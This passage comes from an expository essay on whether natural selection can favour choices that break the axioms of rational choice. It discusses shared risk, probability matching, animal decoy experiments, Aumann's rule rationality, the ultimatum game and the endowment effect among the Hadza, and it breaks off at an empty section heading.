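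Robson recognised the danger of "just-so stories" and wanted models general enough to yield new predictions. He and Robalino predict that, because ancestral populations barely grew over the long run, people whose ancestors faced higher death rates should be more impatient today. In a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, Swedes were among the most patient and Egyptians among the impatient. Robson and Robalino ask whether birth and death rates were historically lower in Sweden than in Egypt, as their theory requires, but give no figures.

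## Can natural selection favour choices that break the axioms?

Consistent preferences usually help an animal leave more descendants, but in some conditions the type that leaves the most descendants breaks one of the axioms of rational choice. The simplest case arises when chance affects the whole population in the same way.

### Shared luck

Imagine animals that breed once and then die. They can feed in a safe place, where they average 1.4 offspring each, or in a risky place, where they average 3 in a good year and 0.5 in an equally likely bad year. Suppose first that each animal's luck is separate, so half of the risky feeders do well every year. A large group of risky feeders then multiplies by 1.75 a generation and outgrows the safe feeders.

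Now suppose that the weather decides the outcome for all the risky feeders at once. The group multiplies by 3 in a good year and by 0.5 in a bad one. A good year and a bad year together multiply it by 1.5, or about 1.22 a generation (the square root of 1.5), so it grows more slowly than the safe feeders. After ten generations, half of them good, one risky feeder has about 8 descendants and one safe feeder has 29. If each risky feeder's luck were separate, a risky feeder would have had 269.

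Each risky feeder faces the same odds whether luck is separate or shared. An animal whose utility depended only on its own offspring would therefore have to make the same choice in both cases, but selection favours the risky place when luck is separate and works against it when luck is shared. Robson published this argument in 1996. Robson and Robalino note that the resulting preferences are not purely selfish, because the animal's best choice depends on what happens to others, even though only the number of its descendants counts in the model.

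The economist Philip Curry showed in 2001 that expected utility theory can still hold if the animal cares about its own offspring divided by the average number that others have. An extra offspring in a year when everyone has three makes up a smaller share of the next generation than an extra one in a bad year. Such an animal therefore dislikes having good luck at the same time as everyone else.

When luck is shared, a type grows faster by sending some of its members to the risky place than by keeping them all in the safe one. If it sends 34% there, it multiplies by about 1.94 in good years and 1.09 in bad ones, or 1.46 a generation on average, compared with 1.4 for a type that always plays safe. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, prove more generally that under shared risk the fastest-growing population contains a mixture of bold and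 cautious members. The boldest would accept a gamble whenever its ordinary average beats the safe amount, while the most cautious would accept it only if its harmonic mean does. In the example above, the ordinary average is 1.75 and the harmonic mean is 2 / (1/3 + 1/0.5), or 0.86. The safe amount, 1.4, lies between them, so some members should gamble and others shouldn't. Selection could therefore help to explain why people differ so much in their attitude to risk.

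### Probability matching

In a common laboratory task, people repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on. One comes on 75% of the time, at random. The best policy is to guess that light every time, which is right 75% of the time, but many people guess it on about 75% of trials, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. They are then right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

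Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, derive the habit from a model in which birds that nest in the same place succeed or fail together. Birds nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In sunny years, which come 75% of the time, only valley nests produce young, because the plateau is too hot and dry. In rainy years the valley floods and only plateau nests succeed. Choosing the valley every year gives an individual bird the best odds of producing young, but a type whose members all do so dies out in the first rainy year.

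Suppose that a successful nest produces 3 young and that a share f of the type nests in the valley. The type multiplies by 3f in a sunny year and by 3(1 − f) in a rainy one, so its long-run growth rate is

0.75 × ln(3f) + 0.25 × ln(3(1 − f))

This is highest where 0.75/f = 0.25/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.75. The type then grows by a factor of about 1.71 each generation, compared with 1.5 if it split evenly and 1.56 if 90% of its members chose the valley. The birds don't need to know about each other to split in the right proportions, as a large group will do so if each bird inherits a 75% chance of choosing the valley. William Cooper and Robert Kaplan had made the general case for such behaviour in 1982 and called it adaptive coin-flipping.

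Under the independence axiom, a random choice between two options cannot be better than both, because the value of a mixture always lies between the values of its parts. In the model, a type that randomises beats both a type that always picks the valley and a type that always picks the plateau. The gain goes to the type, not the individual, since birds that happen to choose the plateau have only a 25% chance of raising any young.

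Exact matching depends on the assumption that a nest in the wrong place produces nothing. If it still produced half a chick on average, the best share for the valley would be 85%. If it produced one chick, every bird should choose the valley. This weakens the model as an explanation of why people match so closely in the laboratory, where a wrong guess costs a few cents. Another explanation is that people are looking for a pattern in the lights. In a 2008 study by Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler, people who matched were better at finding a pattern when there was one.

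### When does shared risk matter?

Robson's argument assumes that everyone breeds at the same time, in separate generations. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, modelled a population in which births and deaths happen continuously. In their model, environmental changes in birth and death rates have the same effect on long-run growth whether they hit all animals together or each one separately. For example, if a population grows at 10% a year in good spells and 2% in bad ones, and spends half its time in each, its long-run growth is 6%, the same as if each animal had its own good and bad spells. An animal born in a good spell can breed before the spell ends, which makes up for the disadvantage of sharing the same luck.

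Robatto and Szentes conclude that selection should make animals more cautious about sudden shared disasters but not about shared variations in the weather. A 10% chance each year of a disaster that kills half the population lowers the long-run growth rate by about 6.9 percentage points, whereas a separate 5% risk of death for each animal lowers it by only 5.1. Our ancestors may have suffered such disasters. Robson and Robalino cite a 2023 genetic study which inferred that the human line shrank from about 100,000 individuals to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago, though other geneticists have questioned the method.

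Heller and Robson (2021) point out that the continuous model makes the two kinds of risk equivalent only if birth and death rates are the same at every age. This is never true of real animals, which cannot breed on the day they are born. Robson and Samuelson showed in 2019 that once age matters, shared and separate risk generally differ again, and separate risk is usually, but not always, better. If all animals breed at the same age, the result is essentially the same as in Robson's original model. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect people to dislike shared risk, but it does not predict how strongly.

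Oprea and Robalino tested this in an experiment that Robson and Robalino describe. Each person chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50, and then a laser fired at a random height. They earned a fixed sum per box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. Stacking 25 boxes gives the highest average winnings, but people playing alone stacked 19.5 on average.

In a second version, the person's choice also set the height of 30 other people's stacks, and a single laser fired at all of them. The person's own odds were the same as before, but everyone now won or lost together. People became slightly more cautious, perhaps only because they disliked risking other people's money. To rule that out, Oprea and Robalino ran a third version in which the 30 others had already chosen their own stacks. People were again more cautious than when they played alone, but they could have been copying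 the others' stacks. So in a fourth version, Oprea and Robalino hung the person's stack from the ceiling, where a laser that missed the other stacks tended to hit it, and the extra caution disappeared.

These results contradict any theory in which people care only about their own winnings, but the effect is small. On a scale where 1 means caring only about the average and lower numbers mean more caution, people scored 0.738 when they played alone and about 0.012 less when they also chose for others. For someone with the average score, the difference is about a fifth of a box. The evolutionary argument also concerns luck shared with a whole population, and sharing it with 30 strangers should make almost no difference to anyone's long-run number of descendants. Robson and Robalino suggest that people may follow a rule of thumb that also applies to small groups. A wish to win when others lose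 would produce the same choices, and people could have learnt that wish from their culture.

### Options that come and go

Animals can also break transitivity and regularity while eating as much as possible. Consider a shorebird with five minutes left to feed before the tide comes in. It may find three kinds of food:

| Food | Energy | Time needed | If the bird leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 3 | 1 minute | it disappears |
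| Clam | 10 | 5 minutes | it stays |
| Snails | 11 | 4 minutes | they stay |

The clam yields nothing until the bird has opened it, which takes the full five minutes. If the bird finds a worm and a clam, it should choose the clam, because 10 is more than 3. If it finds a clam and snails, it should eat the snails, which yield 11. If it finds snails and a worm, it should eat the worm first and then the snails, for a total of 14. An observer who records only the first choice will note that the bird prefers the clam to the worm, the snails to the clam and the worm to the snails, which is a cycle.

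The same bird breaks regularity. It never takes the worm first when offered a worm and a clam, but it always does if it also finds snails. Each of these choices gives it the most food available.

Several biologists have shown that this can happen under more natural conditions. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014), the forager has no deadline and maximises its rate of food gain. It breaks transitivity because an option in front of it may soon disappear or a better one may soon return, and because the food it can see now is a clue to what it will find later. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* applies the idea to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. The developer might prefer house B to house A if only those two were for sale, but houses take different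 times to renovate, so a third house on the market can make A the best purchase.

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, had reached the same result in a different way. In their model, an option can act as insurance against a run of bad luck. A bird that can fall back on a poor but reliable food tomorrow can gamble on a richer one today, so the poor food affects its choice between two others even on days when it doesn't eat the poor one. Pete Trimmer reached a similar conclusion with models of a predator deciding which herd to attack, in which even herds it never attacks affect its decision.

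In all these models the extra option matters because of what may happen next. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* argues that it can matter even if no option is going to disappear. It is one of a group of studies that treat the other options as information. Suppose you have to choose between two wines, A and B, and have no idea which is better. If you learn that B is better than a third wine, D, and all three were picked at random, the chance that B is better than A rises from one half to two thirds. You should now always choose B over A, even though you would never choose D. Marketers who put a poor wine next to B to make B look good are exploiting this sound inference.

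### Hungry starlings

Researchers have reported that honeybees, hummingbirds, jays and even slime moulds break the axioms. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, suspected a flaw in some of these experiments. Researchers can tell a person what each option offers, but an animal has to learn this by trying each one many times. Animals trained on a more generous set of options will be less hungry when tested.

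To check this, Schuck-Paim and colleagues gave starlings a choice between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter delay. Both options brought the same amount of food per second of waiting, but because there was a pause of about a minute between meals, a bird that always took the larger meal would eat more in the long run. They then added one of two decoys, each offering half as much food per second of waiting as the main options. One decoy still brought a large meal after a long wait, so it kept the birds fairly well fed, while the other brought very little food.

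They first left the decoys out and gave the birds the extra food that each decoy would have supplied. Birds that received less extra food chose the larger, later meal more often. Then they trained two groups of six birds with the decoys. In one group, the decoys were allowed to change how much the birds ate, and choices shifted in the same direction as before, though the shift fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Comparing these birds' choices with and without a decoy across the two treatments also showed an apparent breach of regularity, since the smaller meal's share rose when there was a third option. In the other group, the researchers evened out the difference with extra food, and the effect disappeared. In both groups, when the birds were equally well fed, having the decoy on offer at the moment of choice made no difference.

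The experiment had only six birds in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of the decoys. The first result, which involved no decoys, is therefore the stronger evidence. It shows that a difference in food intake as large as the one a decoy causes is enough to change choices. Schuck-Paim and colleagues explain this by supposing that extra food is worth less to a well-fed bird, which therefore loses less by picking the poorer option.

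Schuck-Paim and colleagues reconsidered two earlier studies. In one, grey jays took more risks to reach three raisins instead of one if they had previously chosen between identical single raisins. Those jays had collected about 25 raisins beforehand, against about 62 for the others, so they may have taken risks because their stores were low. In the other, hummingbirds changed their preference between two artificial flowers when a third, poorer one appeared. A bird that went to the poorer flower on a fifth of its visits would have taken in roughly 6% less energy. Neither study tested whether these differences caused the results. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that hunger explains every reported inconsistency.

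### The price of early news

Starlings also show a stranger preference that hunger cannot explain. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) reports experiments in which starlings chose between two options and then waited ten seconds for any food. One option gave food 20% of the time, and a signal showed immediately whether food was coming. The other gave food 50% of the time, but its signals did not show whether food was coming. The birds could not act on this information, yet by the end of training six starlings chose the 20% option 99.9% of the time, giving up 60% of the food they could have had. When the researchers cut that option's chance of food to 10%, the birds still chose it almost every time. Some lost interest at 5%, and all of them did at zero.

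The birds understood the odds. When given a choice between the signals themselves, they mostly preferred the signal for certain food to an uninformative one, and an uninformative one to the signal for no food. Someone who maximises expected utility cares about the final odds and the outcomes, and should ignore information they cannot use.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that such news is usually useful in the wild, because a predator that sees its prey escape can stop chasing. Suppose every chase takes 10 seconds unless the predator gives up. With early news and a 20% chance of success, it completes one chase in five, so it spends 10 seconds chasing per catch. With no news and a 50% chance, it spends 20 seconds. A bird with a built-in preference for early news would do well in such conditions, but would lose food in a laboratory where it has to wait 10 seconds whatever it learns.

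This calculation leaves out the time needed to find the next prey. If that takes more than about three seconds, the 50% option brings in more food even for a predator that can give up. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore assume, based on how animals behave in other experiments, that starlings ignore search time when they compare two options in front of them. The preference would then maximise food only where prey is plentiful. Where prey is scarcer, the bird's response to news would still be useful, but it would get less food because it ignores search time.

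If early news matters because it lets a predator save time, then news that comes just before the outcome should be worthless. The researchers tested this by delaying the signal, and the strong preference for the poorer option did not appear, which supports their account.

A second finding supports the idea that starlings did not evolve to compare options side by side. The time a bird took to accept each option when it appeared alone predicted which one it would choose when both appeared together. The behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty makes a similar point in an interview for Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014). Foraging animals rarely have all their options available at once, so they mostly decide whether to eat what they have found or keep looking. Experiments that offer a simultaneous choice are therefore unusual for them.

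### Worms and flies

The clearest case of real inconsistency comes from the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In the experiments reported in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), researchers put worms on a plate with several odours and counted how many went to each. When the third spot on the plate held only a neutral liquid, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. When a third odour replaced the liquid, only about 10% of the worms went to it, but about twice as many now went to diacetyl as to isoamyl alcohol. Diacetyl's share rose from roughly a third of the worms to well over half, which breaks regularity.

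The hunger objection doesn't apply here, because the worms are innately attracted to these odours and needed no training. The worm study traces the reversal to single sensory neurons, in which one odour alters the response to another. Suppose the neurons respond with a strength of 20 to isoamyl alcohol and 10 to diacetyl. If a third odour halved both responses, the worm would still prefer isoamyl alcohol. If it cut only the response to isoamyl alcohol, from 20 to 5, the worm would prefer diacetyl. A second study from 2019, *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, also points to the way particular circuits scale their responses to the total input.

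Scaling of this kind lets a cell with a limited range respond to both faint and strong smells, so selection may well have favoured it, with inconsistent choices as a side effect. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* treats cases where selection is only an indirect cause as a separate family of Darwinian explanations. The shorebird is different because its inconsistent choices themselves bring in the most food. The third odour may tell the worms something useful, such as which bacteria are nearby, but the reversal can be explained without assuming this.

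Simple animals can also be very consistent. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, let male flies choose between females from several inbred lines, each made up of genetically near-identical flies. The males' choices ranked the lines in a single order with no cycles. Random choices between pairs would produce such an order about 12% of the time with five lines, and the figure drops quickly with more lines. The males also had more offspring with the females they preferred. When the researchers impaired the flies' sight or sense of smell, the ranking stayed largely the same, so the males seem to use several cues that can substitute for each other.

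A fly's choice of mate directly affects how many offspring it has, whereas the worms were responding to a mixture of pure chemicals in a laboratory dish. This may explain why the flies chose consistently and the worms did not, but two species are too few to establish it. The tests also differed. The flies passed a test of transitivity, in which they chose between two kinds of female at a time. Such a test cannot show whether adding a third kind would have changed their choice between the first two, as the third odour did for the worms.

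### Are the axioms worth saving?

The shorebird's preferences become consistent again if we treat its options as plans instead of foods. It ranks "worm, then snails" first (14), followed by snails (11), the clam (10) and the worm alone (3), and it always picks the highest-ranked plan available. The economist Herbert Gintis raised this objection to McNamara and colleagues' model, telling Nature News that there was nothing anomalous in their results, because the forager has more than three options once one counts the chances that each food will appear or vanish.

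Describing the options more fully also makes the choices in the other cases consistent. Schuck-Paim and colleagues mention a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight afterwards, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Nobody would call this diner irrational, because lamb is a different option for a hungry person than for a full one. Animals that avoid shared risk become consistent if each outcome includes how many offspring others have. Starlings that give up food to learn an outcome early become consistent if each outcome includes how long they spend uncertain.

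Each of these repairs adds something different to the description, and each makes the axioms less useful for prediction. Transitivity matters to economists because it lets them infer a third choice from two they have observed. According to the University of Bristol summary, if fruits take different times to eat and an animal prefers an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple, we cannot infer whether it should prefer the orange to the apple. Veit's *What to make of intransitive preferences?* reports that some economists have instead developed theories without transitivity, although introductory textbooks still teach the classical model.

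A repair is more than a relabelling if someone can test it separately. Schuck-Paim and colleagues predicted which way hunger would shift the birds' choices, produced the shift with food alone, and then removed it by feeding the birds equally. But they concede that the direction is hard to predict in general, because other researchers have found that hungrier animals choose the smaller, earlier reward. An explanation that appeals to hunger is therefore worth little unless the researcher measures how hunger affects that choice in that species.

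Treating "diacetyl near the third odour" as a separate option would also make the worms' choices consistent, but it would only redescribe what they did, because nobody has shown that a worm gains anything from the distinction. The account based on neurons is more informative because it implies that a third odour should not change the worms' preference between the other two if it does not affect the cells that detect them.

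## Are human biases good rules applied in unusual cases?

The starlings that gave up food for early news were following a rule that works well in the wild. Robert Aumann, who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, thinks most human biases arise the same way. In his view, people follow rules that usually serve them well, and experimenters find errors because they test people in situations the rules did not evolve to handle.

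### Acts and rules

Aumann (2008), in *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, a lecture, contrasted two kinds of maximising. An act-rational person picks the best act in each situation. A rule-rational person has a rule for each kind of situation that does best on the whole, and follows it even when another act would do better. If situation s comes up with frequency p(s), and following rule r there brings a payoff of u(r(s), s), the best rule is the one with the highest value of

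Σ p(s) × u(r(s), s)

Aumann took the distinction from moral philosophy, where some utilitarians judge each act by its effect on total welfare and others judge general rules, such as the rule against murder. He thinks people seldom choose their rules consciously. One exception was his fellow game theorist Reinhard Selten, who got tired of being caught in the rain in Germany, decided always to carry an umbrella, and carried it through the Negev desert in summer. More often, people follow a feeling. Hunger makes them eat without thinking about energy, which is usually good for them, but some starving concentration camp survivors died because they ate too much after their release.

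Aumann's *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019) says that evolution shapes behaviour as it shapes bodies, adapting it to common situations rather than contrived ones. In the abstract of his 2025 Lindau lecture, *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour*, he calls the mainstream and behavioural positions "perfectly consistent". His slides for *Rule Rationality* (2017) illustrate this with the 2002 Nobel prize, shared by Vernon Smith and Daniel Kahneman. Aumann says Smith studied the usual case, in which people behave rationally, and Kahneman studied the exceptions. This division is too simple, because Smith's experimental markets were as artificial as Kahneman's questions, and Smith also found bubbles in them.

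Burnham (2013) proposed a similar reconciliation using a distinction from biology. A proximate cause is the mechanism that produces a behaviour, and an ultimate cause is the reason selection favoured that mechanism. Behavioural economists mostly study proximate causes. Someone can accept their account of a mechanism and still ask whether it once served a purpose.

### Bees and bank tellers

Aumann's favourite example is an unpublished experiment from about 1985 by the entomologist Andreas Bertsch. Bertsch released young bees among blue and yellow artificial flowers and put nectar only in the blue ones. After a few weeks he switched the nectar to the yellow flowers. According to Aumann, the bees kept returning to the blue flowers until they starved. He explains that bees can learn only early in life which flowers to visit, and that this is enough in a field, where flowers that had nectar last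 week will still have it.

The example is weaker than it sounds. Wild flowers do stop producing nectar, as one species finishes blooming and another starts, so a forager that could never switch would often go hungry. Nigel Raine and Lars Chittka (2012) trained bumblebees to find food in yellow artificial flowers, then moved the food to blue ones, and the bees learned the new colour. Even if Bertsch's bees did starve, the experiment would show only that their rule could fail. Showing that it was the best rule would require comparing it with others in a real field.

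Aumann's treatment of the Linda problem has better support. Tversky and Kahneman published the problem in 1983. People read that Linda is single, outspoken and very bright, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. About 85% choose the second answer, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

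Aumann compares the Linda problem to the riddle in which a traveller going to St Ives meets a man with seven wives, who have sacks full of cats and kittens. The answer is one, since only the traveller was going to St Ives, but listeners who add everything up get 2,802. They assume that a speaker mentions details for a reason, and in ordinary conversation this assumption is nearly always right. Similarly, people who read about Linda's politics assume that her politics are relevant to the question.

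Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1999) asked people to imagine 100 women who fit Linda's description, and to say how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and feminists. Most people did not make the usual error of giving the second group a higher number. This suggests that many people had misunderstood the original question rather than misjudged the probabilities.

But relevance does not explain every case. Tversky and Kahneman also described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and asked students to bet on which sequence would turn up somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence cannot appear without the shorter one, yet about two thirds of the students who played for real money bet on the longer one, presumably because it looks more like the rolls of a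 mostly green die. The instructions contained no irrelevant story that could have misled them. Judging by resemblance may be a good rule elsewhere, but Aumann would need separate evidence to show that.

### Why do people reject unfair offers?

In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, one person proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger. If the stranger accepts, both get their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. They play once and never meet. A stranger who wants only money should accept any offer. But in a 2004 review by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues, people offered 40% of the sum on average, and strangers rejected about one offer in six, mostly low ones.

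Aumann thinks that pride, insult and the wish for revenge make responders in the ultimatum game follow the rule "don't let people kick you in the stomach". In ordinary life, someone who accepts 20 out of 100 becomes known as an easy victim. The feelings that make people refuse such offers operate even in a laboratory where nobody will find out.

A small calculation shows what this explanation assumes. Suppose a person receives 100 insulting offers of 20 over a lifetime. Others hear about the response in 95 cases, and a refusal then brings better treatment worth 30. In the other five cases nobody hears. The totals are:

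- Always accept: 100 × 20 = 2,000
- Always reject: 95 × 30 = 2,850
- Reject only when others will hear: 95 × 30 + 5 × 20 = 2,950

Always rejecting beats always accepting, but rejecting only when others will hear is better still. Always rejecting is therefore the best rule only if the effort or mistakes involved in telling the cases apart outweigh the gain of 1 per offer. If people could follow any rule without effort or mistakes, the best rule would pick the best act every time, and there would be no biases left to explain. Rule rationality therefore always depends on a claim about which rules people can follow.

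People can to some extent tell anonymous games from public ones. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher reported in 2003 that most responders demanded more when later proposers could see their past decisions, though many still turned down low offers in the anonymous game. Responders also reject fewer offers when refusing is expensive. When Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran the game in Indian villages with sums worth several months' pay, rejections almost disappeared. If people abandon a rule when it gets expensive, it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary preference for not being insulted.

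Some evolutionary theorists have tried to explain why responders reject low offers without assuming that rejection has any benefit. A responder who mistakenly refuses 1 out of 10 loses 1, while the proposer loses 9. Selection therefore removes responders who reject low offers more slowly than proposers who make them, and a population with a steady supply of mutants may end up with fairly generous offers. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) re-examined the best-known models of this kind, published by John Gale and colleagues in 1995 and David Rand and colleagues in 2013.

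In the 2013 model, each of 100 simulated people inherits an offer and a lowest acceptable offer, both between 0 and 1. A mutant gets new numbers drawn at random from the whole range, which average 0.5. Mutation therefore raises the population's averages when selection pushes them towards zero, regardless of the game's logic. Akdeniz and van Veelen let mutants differ from their parents by at most 0.1 and found that offers were much lower unless selection was very weak, in which case the averages drift to 0.5 because that is the middle of the range.

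Their more damaging objection is that all these models predict the wrong distribution of lowest acceptable offers. The most common should be close to zero, with higher demands steadily rarer, but this pattern does not appear in experiments. The idea that responders are selfish and merely make noisy mistakes predicts the same decline, so the objection counts against it too. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that a successful model must include some way for the rejecting type to gain.

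In a 2000 model by Martin Nowak and colleagues, proposers in the ultimatum game can find out how little a responder will accept, so people known to refuse low offers receive better ones. Heller and Winter (2015) argue more generally in *Rule Rationality* that a player can gain by treating different games alike if opponents can observe this. The evidence from the ultimatum game therefore favours Aumann's reputation explanation over those based on small errors. It does not show whether the tendency to reject came from genes or from upbringing.

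### False alarms and missed dangers

Some errors cost much more than others, and a good rule will lean towards the cheap ones. Suppose that running from a harmless noise costs 1 and ignoring a predator costs 99. If the chance of a predator is p, running is better when

99p > 1 − p

which means whenever p is above 1%. In a place where 20 noises in 1,000 come from predators, an animal that always runs makes 980 false alarms at a cost of 980. One that never runs loses 20 × 99 = 1,980. Running every time is wrong 98% of the time and still halves the losses. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, since people accept alarms set off by burnt toast to be sure of hearing about a fire.

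Martie Haselton and David Buss developed the idea into error management theory in 2000. They argued that natural selection biases judgement wherever one kind of error has long harmed reproduction more than the other. Their main example was that men overestimate women's sexual interest, because ancestral men lost more by missing a chance to have children than by being rejected.

As Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson argued in 2010, the arithmetic shows that a cautious animal should run, but not that it should believe a predator is there. Someone who correctly thinks the chance is 5%, and knows the possible losses, will run just as fast as someone who thinks it is 60%. The accurate belief is also better for other decisions. If moving camp would mean a loss of 30 but remove the danger completely, the accurate person will stay, because the expected loss from staying is only about 5, while the other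 will move needlessly.

An experimenter can tell an accurate belief from a biased one by making both errors equally bad, for example by paying people for correct guesses about the cause of a noise. Someone with an accurate belief will then say that it is probably the wind, while someone with a biased belief will say that it is a predator. Much of the evidence for error management does not include such a test. Studies of sexual interest have usually compared men's estimates of women's interest with what women say about themselves. Carin Perilloux and Robert Kurzban (2015) found signs that women understate their own interest in such surveys, so the men may have been less wrong than they appeared.

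A biased belief could still evolve if the mind cannot adjust its decisions for how harmful a mistake would be. An animal that runs only when it thinks danger is more likely than not, whatever the stakes, would benefit from overestimating danger. Herold and Netzer explain probability weighting in the same way, as one distortion that makes up for another. Biologists who argue this way need evidence that the mind cannot adjust for the stakes.

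### Page and Kenrick

Page (2022) argues more broadly in *Optimally Irrational* that many of the flaws behavioural economists have described are good solutions to practical problems. For example, the S-shaped utility functions of Robson and Netzer support this view because they suit a mind of limited precision.

The economist Ken Binmore praised the book as the best account he knew of how economics and evolutionary psychology can be combined, but added that future research would doubtless undermine some claims on both sides. Research has already undermined some claims about the biases. Anyone who explained why people weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains would have explained a figure that later studies have reduced. A model in which a bias is useful also does not show that people have the bias for that reason, and there may be several such models for the same bias. A rule may also be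 "good" in the sense that it helps people reproduce, even if it does not help them save for old age.

The psychologist Douglas Kenrick and colleagues proposed a bolder version in 2009 under the name "deep rationality". They argue that people have several sets of preferences rather than one, each serving an ancient goal such as finding a mate or avoiding attack, and that people choose differently depending on which goal is active. In 2012 Kenrick's group tested this and reported that thinking about romance removed men's loss aversion, since a man competing for mates can gain a lot by taking risks, and that thinking about physical danger increased loss aversion in both sexes.

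These results have not held up well. David Shanks and colleagues (2015) reviewed studies reporting that pictures or stories about romance changed men's spending, risk-taking and loss aversion. They found strong signs that researchers had published only the successes or had tried many analyses until one worked. They then ran eight studies of their own with more than 1,600 people, and none reproduced the effect. Kenrick's general idea could still be right, but the original experiments were among the main evidence for it.

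### Would people rather follow a rule?

If people are rule-rational, they might choose to be bound by a rule even when they could decide each case separately. Halevy and Mayraz (2022), in *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, tested this with 324 people, some recruited online and others at the University of Melbourne. In each problem, participants divided a budget among shares in two, three or six companies, and only the shares of one randomly picked company paid out. Spending the whole budget on the cheapest shares gave the highest average payment, while buying the same number of each company's shares guaranteed a fixed payment.

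Participants made ten investment decisions case by case. For another ten problems they designed a single rule, such as spending equally on every company whose shares cost no more than twice as much as the cheapest. Then they chose which method to use for the last ten problems, and two thirds chose the rule.

The rules could produce only some of the possible portfolios, so someone with a definite utility function would almost always have done better to decide case by case. Only 28% of those who chose the rule picked one that matches a simple utility function. Some of the available rules cannot match any. Suppose the budget is 450 and the rule is to buy equal numbers of shares in every company priced at up to twice the cheapest:

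| Share prices | Shares bought | Cost of the other row's shares at these prices |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 12, 14 | 25, 25, 0 | about 436 |
| 8, 9, 16 | 13.6, 13.6, 13.6 | 425 |

In each case the person could have bought the other portfolio and had money left over, so the choices contradict each other.

People do not seem to prefer the rule because it saves effort. When the number of companies rose from two to six, the share of people whose case-by-case choices were fully consistent fell from 78% to 50%, which suggests that the task got much harder, but the rule was about as popular (68% with two companies and 70% with six). People who chose the rule did not hurry through the optional survey at the end either. The preference ranged from 79% of the online workers to 49% of the Melbourne participants, and Halevy and Mayraz suspect that some of the Melbourne group never became comfortable with the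 software for designing rules.

This is good evidence that many people like to decide by rule, but it only partly supports Aumann. Aumann's rules serve a goal that the person already has, such as getting food or keeping a reputation. Halevy and Mayraz think their participants had no definite preferences between portfolios and adopted a reasonable rule because they needed some way to choose. If so, one cannot ask whether the rule does best on the whole, because there is nothing for it to maximise. The participants also designed their rules consciously within an hour, whereas Aumann's rules are mostly old and unconscious.

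Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms*, searched existing data on choices between lotteries for rules such as picking the option whose most likely payoff is higher. In the largest of three datasets, with 686 people, a few such rules fit most people's choices better than they would have fit choices made by following prospect theory with some random error. The difference was small, and in another dataset it was barely detectable.

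### Attachment to possessions

Researchers have tested the evolutionary claim most directly with the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue one's possessions. Steffen Huck and colleagues suggested in 2005 that this tendency evolved because it makes people tougher bargainers. If the effect is part of human nature, it should appear in people who live as our ancestors did.

Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, tested 91 adults among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers who live around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania. Each person received one of two kinds of biscuit, chosen at random, and could swap it for the other. They then did the same with two lighters. In remote camps 53% swapped, close to the half expected without an endowment effect. In camps near the village of Mangola, where tourists visit and buy bows and arrows, only 25% did.

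List had found the smallest endowment effect among the dealers with the most trading experience, but among the Hadza, the people with the least contact with markets showed none. Apicella and colleagues warn against concluding that markets cause the effect, because the Hadza near Mangola had also met new goods and watched how Westerners behave. They do rule out genetic change as the explanation. Tourist traffic at Mangola grew from about one car a week in 1995 to between 10 and 20 in 2010, so the difference between the camps arose much too quickly for that.

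Another possibility is that people kept the item out of politeness. In their *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2013), Apicella and colleagues explain that they ran the test on the last day in each camp, when the researcher usually hands out presents, and that in one version they told people the item was a gift. Baratgin, Godin and Jamet argue in *How the Custom Suppresses the Endowment Effect* (2022) that Westerners think it rude to exchange a present, and that the Hadza near Mangola may have picked up this rule.

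Baratgin and colleagues tested the idea with the Kanak of New Caledonia, who learn French manners at school but have a tradition in which a gift begins an exchange. When a French experimenter ran the test in French, Kanak participants kept what they had been given, as French participants do. When a Kanak experimenter ran it in a Kanak language, about half swapped. A fixed tendency to overvalue possessions cannot explain this difference.

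Owners also tend to ask more for a thing than buyers will pay, and this may have another cause. *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market* (Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues, 2020) found that owning an item did not change what people thought of its quality or its proper market price. The results suggest that owners and buyers both want a good deal, so owners ask a high price and buyers offer a low one. This rule works well in a bazaar, but it leads people to give an opening bid when a researcher asks for their true valuation.

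### What the monkeys show

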